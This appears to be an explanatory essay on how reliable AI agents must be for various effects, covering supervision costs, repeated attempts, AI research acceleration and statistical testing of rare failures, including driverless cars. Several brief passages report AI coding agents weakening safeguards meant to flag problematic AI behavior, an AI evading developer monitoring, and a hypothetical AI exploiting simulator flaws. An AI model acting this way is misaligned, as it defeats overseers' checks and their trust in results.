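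In practice, checkers who almost never find a mistake tend to stop looking carefully. If the share of failures they catch drops from 90% to 50%, the break-even point moves from one failure in 450 to one in 250. Unsupervised work then becomes the cheaper option at a lower level of reliability, but only because the checkers are catching fewer failures.

The formula also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy and the damage that the owner doesn't pay for. A business can't treat a single $10 million loss as equivalent to a thousand losses of $10,000 if the single loss would bankrupt it. And if half of each $10,000 loss falls on customers or strangers, the owner will want to stop checking once failures fall to one in 225, although society would be better off if the checks continued until failures fell to one in 450. Unreliable agents could spread quickly under these conditions, so widespread unsupervised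 use wouldn't prove that the agents were reliable enough for everyone else.

Checking only the riskiest tasks could be much cheaper. Suppose a filter picks out 5% of tasks that contain 90% of the failures. At one failure in 100, checking those tasks costs an average of $1 per task and catches 81% of failures. The total cost is $20 per task, compared with $30 for checking everything. The hard part is building the filter. An agent's own confidence is a poor guide, since Rabanser and colleagues found that on one benchmark most models couldn't distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones better than chance. The type of action is probably a better guide. For example, a business could require a human signature before an agent deletes a database, however confident the agent is.

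### Assisting people and replacing them

Rabanser and colleagues tell businesses to distinguish augmentation, where AI helps a person, from automation, where it makes decisions directly. They accept lower reliability in tools that assist, because a person reviews the output. In creative writing, inconsistency can even be desirable, since users don't want the same story every time. For unattended work, they consider reliability "non-negotiable". They suggest that the gap between capability and reliability is one reason AI hasn't yet had the rapid effects on jobs that people expected from AGI, along with others, such as how slowly organizations change.

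AI that only assists people could still be transformative. If a task takes a person an hour and checking an agent's version takes 12 minutes, one person with enough agents can get through five times as much work. A fivefold rise in output per person across most office work might well satisfy Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, even with a person checking every result.

AI agents that only assist workers can still eliminate jobs. If agents make a firm's accountants five times as productive, but customers want only twice as much accounting when it gets cheaper, the firm needs 40% as many accountants. The agents would have replaced most of the accountants, even though no agent was reliable enough to replace any one of them on its own.

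Supervision does limit how much output can grow. With 12-minute checks, output can't rise more than fivefold, no matter how many agents the firm runs or how fast they become, because the firm runs out of people to check their work. Cutting the check to one minute would raise the limit to sixtyfold. If no checks were needed, output would depend on the number of chips, which companies can increase much faster than the number of trained people. The most extreme forecasts of economic growth from AI depend on removing the checks, so they require reliable agents.

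Removing the last bit of human involvement also saves more than the few minutes a person spends helping. A business whose agents need help once a day must still have someone available who understands the work and has the access and tools to fix problems. Keeping that person available is a large part of the expense of having a human do the job.

### Weak links in production

Jobs consist of many tasks, and a product often depends on all of them. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) presents the classic model of this kind of production. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the shuttle's thousands of other parts were fine.

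In Kremer's model, each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the product's value that survives the task. Ignoring capital, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so one bad enough worker can ruin everyone else's work. The steps in an agent's work compound in the same way, but Kremer's model applies the multiplication to a whole team or company.

Suppose a product is worth $1 million if nothing goes wrong, and ten people each work on it with a quality of 0.99. If their qualities multiply, the product's expected value is about $904,000. Replacing one of them with an agent whose quality is 0.9 lowers this to $822,000, so the replacement is a mistake unless it saves more than $82,000. But if the other nine workers have a quality of only 0.8, replacing the one good worker with the same agent lowers the expected value by only about $12,000. Unreliable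 agents should therefore spread first where the other work is already sloppy, and last where it is excellent. AI could take over low-budget advertising long before it has much effect on fields such as aircraft manufacturing.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the model to automation in *O-Ring Automation*, adding that a worker has limited time to divide between tasks. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. An agent can therefore be worth using even where it does a task worse than the person it replaces. Suppose a worker does two tasks with a quality of 0.9 each, which gives 0.81 overall. If an agent takes over one with a quality of 0.88, and the worker uses the freed time to improve the other to 0.97, overall quality rises to 0.85.

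The same effect makes it harder to automate what remains. Before any automation, the agent's 0.88 was only slightly worse than the worker's 0.9. Now the agent would have to replace a worker who achieves 0.97, and handing over the second task would reduce overall quality to 0.77. So unreliable AI may take over many tasks in a job and make the remaining human more valuable, while the last few tasks require a much more reliable agent. Under this model, counting the tasks AI can do overstates how close it is to doing the job.

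The O-ring model is a good argument that replacing people requires reliability, but it depends on mistakes reaching the final product. A company that inspects each part before using it can throw away the bad ones and lose only the cost of those parts. Kremer also assumes that several careless workers can't replace one careful worker. This is clearly false for some kinds of work, because workers can try many times and keep only the attempt that succeeded.

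### When one success is enough

Suppose an AI solves a problem on only 1% of independent attempts, and there is a cheap way to recognize a correct solution. The chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after about 300. An AI that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts needs about 3,000 to have the same chance. It would be a hopeless employee, but it would usually solve the problem. (Correlated failures make extra attempts less useful, and no number of them helps if the AI can't solve the problem at all.)

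How well repeated attempts work depends on the cost of checking them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs a and a check costs v, each solution therefore costs an average of (a + v)/p. At $5 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a solution costs $500 if checking is free, but $20,500 if an expert has to spend $200 worth of time checking each attempt.

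The check must also be accurate. Suppose it never rejects a correct solution but accepts 1% of wrong ones. Since 99 in 100 attempts are wrong, about half of the accepted solutions would be wrong. For an accepted solution to be 99% likely to be right, the checker can accept only about one in 10,000 wrong solutions. This case still requires a highly reliable system, but that system can be the checker rather than the AI.

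Mathematics comes closest to having such a checker. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, using a small core of code that mathematicians have good reason to trust. Once GPT-6 Astra had formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, the number of earlier failed attempts didn't matter. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but reading a statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

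Software development can work similarly when good tests are available. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 post from an AI safety organization, describes how agents manage programming projects that would take people months or years. The agent writes tests, then keeps changing the program to pass more of them. It often gets confused or makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of these mistakes, so it can try again. Several AIs can write tests independently so that an error in one set does less damage.

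The author gave agents two projects, each of which would have taken people between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One project nearly matched or even beat a fairly complex commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features in others. The code quality was low, and the agents tended to decide they had finished before trying any serious improvements. The author had to keep reminding them of their priorities. Agents seemed especially good at rewriting existing software, where the old program shows what the new one should do. The author also mentions a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

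This is a huge amount of work from agents that the same author considers unreliable. The post estimates that on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, AI could complete projects that would take a human between a month and several years, but only about half the time. At a 90% success rate, it suggests projects of hours or days. The 90% estimate is more relevant unless the user can discard the failed projects.

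However, tests can be wrong in ways that an AI learns to exploit. A comment on NicholasKees's post describes a hypothetical AI that learns to design airliners in a simulator. Its designs score better than any human's, but the real aircraft crash because the simulator is slightly inaccurate. Running the AI 300 times and choosing the highest-scoring design would make this worse if exploiting the simulator's errors raises the score.

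In many fields, checking an AI's output properly is expensive. Suppose a clinical trial costs $100 million and 1% of the drugs an AI proposes work. Each successful drug would then cost an average of $10 billion in trials. Raising the success rate to 10% would cut that to $1 billion, so how often the AI is right matters a great deal in medicine. Even if an AI has many excellent ideas, someone has to find them among the bad ones before patients benefit.

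### AI research as a test case

AI research falls between proving theorems and testing drugs in how easily its results can be checked. Some results are easy to check, while others take expensive experiments or good judgment. The effects of unreliable agents may also matter most in AI research, since better AI research produces better AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only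 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

None of this is close to 99% reliability, but researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher's usage in October came to $2,400 per day at list prices. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

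An agent that fails more than half the time can still save researchers time, which could explain why it is so popular. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and writing instructions for an agent and checking the result takes 25 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. Delegating saves time on average whenever the agent's success rate is above 25/180, or 14%. At March's rate of 23%, it saves an average of 16 minutes per task. At October's rate of 46%, it saves 58 minutes, nearly a third of the total. On these assumptions, the time saved more than tripled when the success rate doubled. The true savings could be greater if failed attempts contain useful work, or smaller if the researcher misses subtle mistakes.

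*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

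The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

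OpenAI's success rates may not apply to Anthropic, so the two findings don't show that agents with a 46% success rate doubled the pace of research. Together, though, they are fairly good evidence that AI can speed up research substantially before anyone can leave it to work alone. Researchers choose which results to keep, and most failed experiments waste only time and computing. But some failures do more harm. EconoTimes also mentions an October report in which OpenAI described two of its coding agents weakening safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

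Another argument is that reliability needn't come first, because unreliable agents could help people build more reliable ones. A reliability threshold would then exclude the systems that started the transformation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks something like this may happen soon. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He points out that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

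This might be right, but as Lorica notes, the evidence for acceleration mostly comes from tasks with clear answers. Models could improve twice as fast at these tasks without their rare failures becoming rarer any faster. Redwood Research's post also argues that most AI research isn't easy to check. When the author gave agents a difficult research problem, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. More attempts don't help much if nobody can easily tell which ideas are good.

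### Why danger thresholds don't wait for reliability

AI companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. There is a strong case for basing these thresholds on peak capability, because one success can be enough to do the harm.

Unlike an employer, who suffers from every mistake an agent makes, an attacker can ignore the failures. Someone trying to break into a server usually knows at once whether an attack worked, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time gives them a 95% chance of getting in within about 300 independent attempts. Large numbers of users have the same effect. If 10,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. A company that waited to act until its model succeeded in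 90% of attempts would act far too late.

Warnings also have to come early enough for people to act on them. Suppose a model's success rate at some dangerous task rises from 1% to 90% over 18 months of development, and adequate safeguards take a year to build. If work on them starts when the model crosses a 1% threshold, they will be ready six months before it reaches 90%, whereas with a 90% threshold they will be ready a year after. Some early warnings will be about models that never become dangerous, but those false alarms seem worth accepting when the potential harm is catastrophic.

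Attackers sometimes need reliability too. Failed attempts can attract the police or trigger a network alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each failure has a 20% chance of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the campaign. The overall chance of success is then only about 5%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. An AI trying to evade its developers' monitoring faces the same problem if they would shut it down after catching it once. Attempts at making a pathogen are also hard to repeat when each one takes weeks of laboratory work and it isn't obvious whether the product is dangerous. Peak capability is therefore a better measure of danger for hacking than for these other threats. Basing a warning on peak capability still makes sense, because the detection rate depends on defenses that might fail or not exist.

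Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a warning can depend on an AI system's effects as well as its abilities. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's investigation that Anthropic seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Agents can speed up research without working alone, so unreliable ones can trigger this warning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is low. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for relying on a small and poorly designed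 staff survey, and for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage of automation. An evaluator who looks only for an AI that can do all of the research by itself would also miss this possibility.

### Which effects need reliability?

An AI can therefore be dangerous, or have transformed a field of research, while being too unreliable to do an ordinary office job alone. How much reliability an effect needs depends on who deals with the failures:

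| Effect | What happens to failures | Does the AI have to be reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| New proofs and well-tested software | A program rejects them | No, but the checker does |
| New drugs and physical designs | Expensive trials reject them | Moderately, to keep the number of trials down |
| Faster work by people who check the results | A person catches most of them | Only enough to save more time than checking takes |
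| Robots in closed workplaces | The owner pays for limited damage | Enough to produce more than they destroy |
| Replacing people in whole jobs | They reach customers and colleagues | Yes, and more so when mistakes are expensive |
| Running power grids or hospitals alone | They can spread or kill people | Yes, to a very high standard |
| Misuse with cheap and hidden retries | The attacker tries again | No |
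| Misuse where failure exposes the attacker | The attacker gets caught | To some extent |

The industrial revolution is a reason not to require reliability for everything in the table. Steam boilers exploded throughout the 19th century and killed thousands of people, and early machines needed constant attention from workers. These machines transformed society anyway, because a worker could produce far more with an unreliable machine than without one. AI could do the same with people checking its work.

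But steam engines had people to supervise them. AI agents have to be reliable if "transformative" means that they run most of the economy without people, or that the number of people available to check their work no longer limits growth. A forecaster who expects only much faster research, or much more output from each worker, can leave reliability out of the definition.

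## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

Before agents replace people or run a power grid alone, someone has to show that the agents rarely fail. The simplest way is a zero-failure test. Testers run the system many times, and if nothing goes wrong, they work out how high its failure rate could still be. The calculation is easy, but the number of trials needed grows very quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls.

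Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. (This is where the 61% chance of missing agent C's deletions came from.) Testers want n to be large enough that a system with this failure rate would rarely get through. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

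n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one task a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 7 months |
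| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 6 years |

Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work to achieve, as Karpathy thinks, it takes ten times as many trials to verify as the one before. Testers can run many copies of an agent at once to save time, but they still have to check whether each task went well. At $20 per check, the price in the previous section's example, checking 3 million results would cost $60 million. A program could detect a deleted database for much less, but probably not a subtle mistake in a contract.

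The phrase "95% confidence" comes from the 5% in the formula. It means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. A company that tested 20 agents, all exactly at the limit, should expect one to pass. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials (4.6/p instead of 3/p).

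The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the test has the same mix of situations as real use. (Whether AI agents meet these assumptions is a question for a later section.)

Doctors use the rule to interpret good safety records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it when surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%.

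### When some of the trials fail

A good system can easily fail a zero-failure test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has half the failure rate that a limit of one in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

Testers can allow for some failures by running a longer test. Let m = np be the number of failures they would expect from a system exactly at the limit. When p is small, the chance of no failures is e^(−m), the chance of exactly one is m·e^(−m), and the chance of exactly two is (m²/2)·e^(−m). To allow one failure, they solve

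e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m ≈ 4.7. Allowing two failures adds the m²/2 term inside the brackets and gives m ≈ 6.3.

| Failures observed | Expected failures at the limit (m) | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 118 | 118,000 |

The first failure therefore lengthens the test by more than half. Longer tests are fairer to good systems, though. A test that allows 100 failures in 118,000 trials accepts an observed rate of about one in 1,180, so a system only has to be slightly better than the limit to pass.

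Before they start, testers need to decide how many failures to allow. A company might plan 3,000 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,700 to make up for it. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test after every failure would raise that chance further.

Developers usually try to fix whatever caused a failure, which leaves them with a different system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a driverless car after a death could make the earlier data obsolete. Strictly speaking, the count of trials would then have to start again from zero.

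### How far would driverless cars have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applies this kind of arithmetic to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, so the benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report calculates how many miles of driving it would take to answer three questions about the safety of driverless cars.

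For self-driving cars, the easiest claim to test is that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars killed no one during the test, then by the rule of three they would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. By 2016, Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

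Even good cars will probably kill someone eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of driving it would take to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths has a random variation of about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x on each side. That margin is 20% of x when x is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

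Finally, they asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than people. If the cars are really 20% safer, driving 5 billion miles gives only a 50% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
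|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The journal version, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), has the same headline range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Both versions conclude that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety".

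The billions come from trying to detect a small difference between two tiny rates, and much safer cars would need far less driving. Cars that were ten times safer than people would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. (The formula in the RAND report would give only 70 million miles for cars this safe. That can't be right, since even a perfect record takes 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that breaks down when the cars would be expected to cause less than one death.)

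The human benchmark has also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock treated it as fixed and known, and they say that accounting for its uncertainty would require even more miles of testing.

"Driving to Safety" recommends pilot studies, other kinds of testing, and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in, rather than keeping driverless cars off the roads for centuries. It also describes failing to identify safe cars as a serious error, because people would keep dying in crashes that those cars could have avoided.

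### Can crashes stand in for deaths?

There are about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a test that counts crashes needs only about 1/174 as many miles as one that counts deaths. The RAND fleet could drive the necessary 1.6 million miles in a month. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued for using crashes as a stand-in for deaths because seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing people. He thought 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could complete the test in a year.

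The website Driverless Future argues that the largest flaw in the RAND argument is that it neglects this correlation. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, and according to the site, it is very hard to think of plausible reasons why it wouldn't be.

A self-driving car could have fewer crashes than human drivers but worse ones. It might avoid many scrapes by being extremely careful in slow traffic, and still fail to recognize an overturned truck on a highway.

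Suppose a driverless model crashes half as often as human drivers do. It is at least as safe as they are if it causes no more than one death per 87 crashes. Showing this takes about 261 crashes (3 × 87) without a death, and at that crash rate the cars would have to drive 275 million miles, the same number as before. Crash data can give a faster answer only if people already have good reason to believe that the new cars' crashes are no deadlier than ordinary ones. That belief is reasonable, since the seat belts and the physics are the same, but a short test doesn't check it.

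A stand-in must also be counted the same way on both sides of the comparison. Human drivers report 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 when unreported crashes are included. A driverless fleet that logged every collision, however minor, and recorded 300 over the same distance would look worse than human drivers on the first figure and better on the second.

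Some stand-ins measure safety less well than crashes do. Companies that test driverless cars also count disengagements, the times a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn that using disengagements to measure safety is misleading and encourages companies to reduce disengagements instead of accidents. A company could do this by telling its drivers to intervene less. And as the cars get better, the drivers may trust them too much and fail to take over when they should.

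Driverless Future also objects to counting miles, since some miles are much easier than others. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of US traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of fatal crashes, so a fleet that drove only on interstates would need roughly twice as many miles without a fatal crash to match human drivers there. The site suggests measuring exposure in hours or in intersections crossed. This is a good point about the operational profile, but it doesn't make it any easier to show that failures are rare.

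Several of the site's other objections would lengthen the test. One is that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. With 2015 data, this raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million. Another is that the public won't accept cars that are only as safe as the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or texting. A standard twice as strict would double the clean miles needed.

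Its best objection to the RAND calculation is that a driverless car's failure rate isn't constant. When one car crashes, the developer can fix the fault in every car or ground the whole fleet. The calculation ignores this feedback, which should make the cars safer over time. But researchers had studied the effect of fixing faults in software more than 20 years earlier, and found that it didn't remove the need for long tests.

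### Earlier results on software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average, and one failure wouldn't be enough for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

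Systems that make few decisions are an exception if people can test them much faster than they run. If a program handles only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so it doesn't qualify.

Butler and Finelli then checked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the common bugs first, and the rarer ones take longer to appear.

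Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Testers would need another impossibly long test to show that joint failures are rare enough.

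Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something people can have degrees of belief about. They started with an observer who knows nothing about a program and considers all failure rates equally likely. After the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer's probability that it will last for a further time t is

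t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

They also found that fixing faults gives diminishing returns. After a military command system had failed 40 times, its total testing time was 22 times its expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70, so testing time had grown faster than reliability. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and the only way to be confident that one hasn't seems to be another long run without failures. This weakens the argument about fixing every driverless car at once, because a bad update would also reach every car.

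Good engineering practice doesn't provide enough evidence either. Someone who knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and has seen it work on all n similar projects, should put its chance of working next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify only 90% confidence in a ninth.

Extremely reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the software-controlled switches in the American telephone network, which reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them for years, and a test before deployment couldn't have shown it.

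In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that this basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more testing, but that raised new doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program judging the results was correct. They also complained that people had attributed to them fixed numerical limits on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and in some cases on how much testing people can afford.

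### How much can prior knowledge help?

The rule of three uses only a system's test results, so it can lead to unreasonable conclusions when people already know something else about the system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, which is 12 times the old rate. Few doctors would consider a rate that high plausible if the two substances were similar.

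A Bayesian would describe what doctors believed before the trial as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the results. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% limit fell to 0.11%. The rule of three gives a limit 16 times higher from the same data.

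However, more than one prior fits these two modest assumptions. The curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted gives about a two-thirds chance, before the trial, that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in a million. That is a strange implication, and doctors who agreed with both assumptions might well disagree with it, yet it accounts for much of the low final figure.

When the data contain no failures, the limit depends heavily on the prior, even if the prior is meant to be "neutral". One standard choice treats all rates as equally likely and gives a limit of 1.8%, as before. Another common choice gives about 1.1%, and more extreme versions can push the limit as close to zero as one likes. These priors would roughly agree if the data contained plenty of failures.

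Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let assessors use prior knowledge without specifying a full prior distribution. They state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that this car meets its safety goal". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favorable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND problem. In its example, the developer's goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the test has to give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

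If nobody dies during the test, then in the worst case the car either just meets its goal, with a death rate of ε per mile, or is barely worse than human drivers, with a rate of p. A mile without a death is slightly more likely if the car meets its goal, so n such miles multiply the odds that it does by about e^((p − ε)n). An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 (95% confidence), so the odds must grow by a factor of 19/9. That takes about 69 million miles without a death.

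| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The figures for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two come from the same formula. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Starting at 90% cuts the requirement by three-quarters, to 69 million miles, but those miles only raise the assessor's confidence to 95%.

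So the method is only as good as the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without relying on machine learning. Engineers could check such a system much more thoroughly than a neural network, and could look at how often similar systems had proved safe. That might justify a strong prior, but it's still bold to claim 90% confidence that a new car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about software. They showed that after a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, someone can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they believed nearly that much before the test.

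When the required reliability is less extreme, a strong prior saves about the same proportion of the testing, but the remaining test is practical to run. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials and want 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. They would need about 830 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000.

One death can cancel the benefit of a strong prior. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after a single death, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident. After a death, the worst case becomes that a car that meets its goal would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet its goal.

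A pessimistic estimate of one risk can also make another risk look too small. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If her doctors had used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. A more realistic rate gave 5.3%, and she did have the disorder. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a prior that gives the worst case for one measure of reliability can be too optimistic for another.

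Poor records can cause the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that it failed, assessors can't tell which kind of failure occurred, and Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious treatment of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Sometimes it's unclear whether the monitor failed at all. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

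Prior knowledge also helps less when the system changes. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that the 90% prior requires, and its developer then releases a new version. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million more clean miles if assessors are 99% sure, and about 170 million if they are 80% sure. The second figure is more than the original version needed, because assessors were 90% confident in that version before it drove at all, but in the worst case can be only 70% confident in the new one.

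## How was the safety of driverless cars tested in practice?

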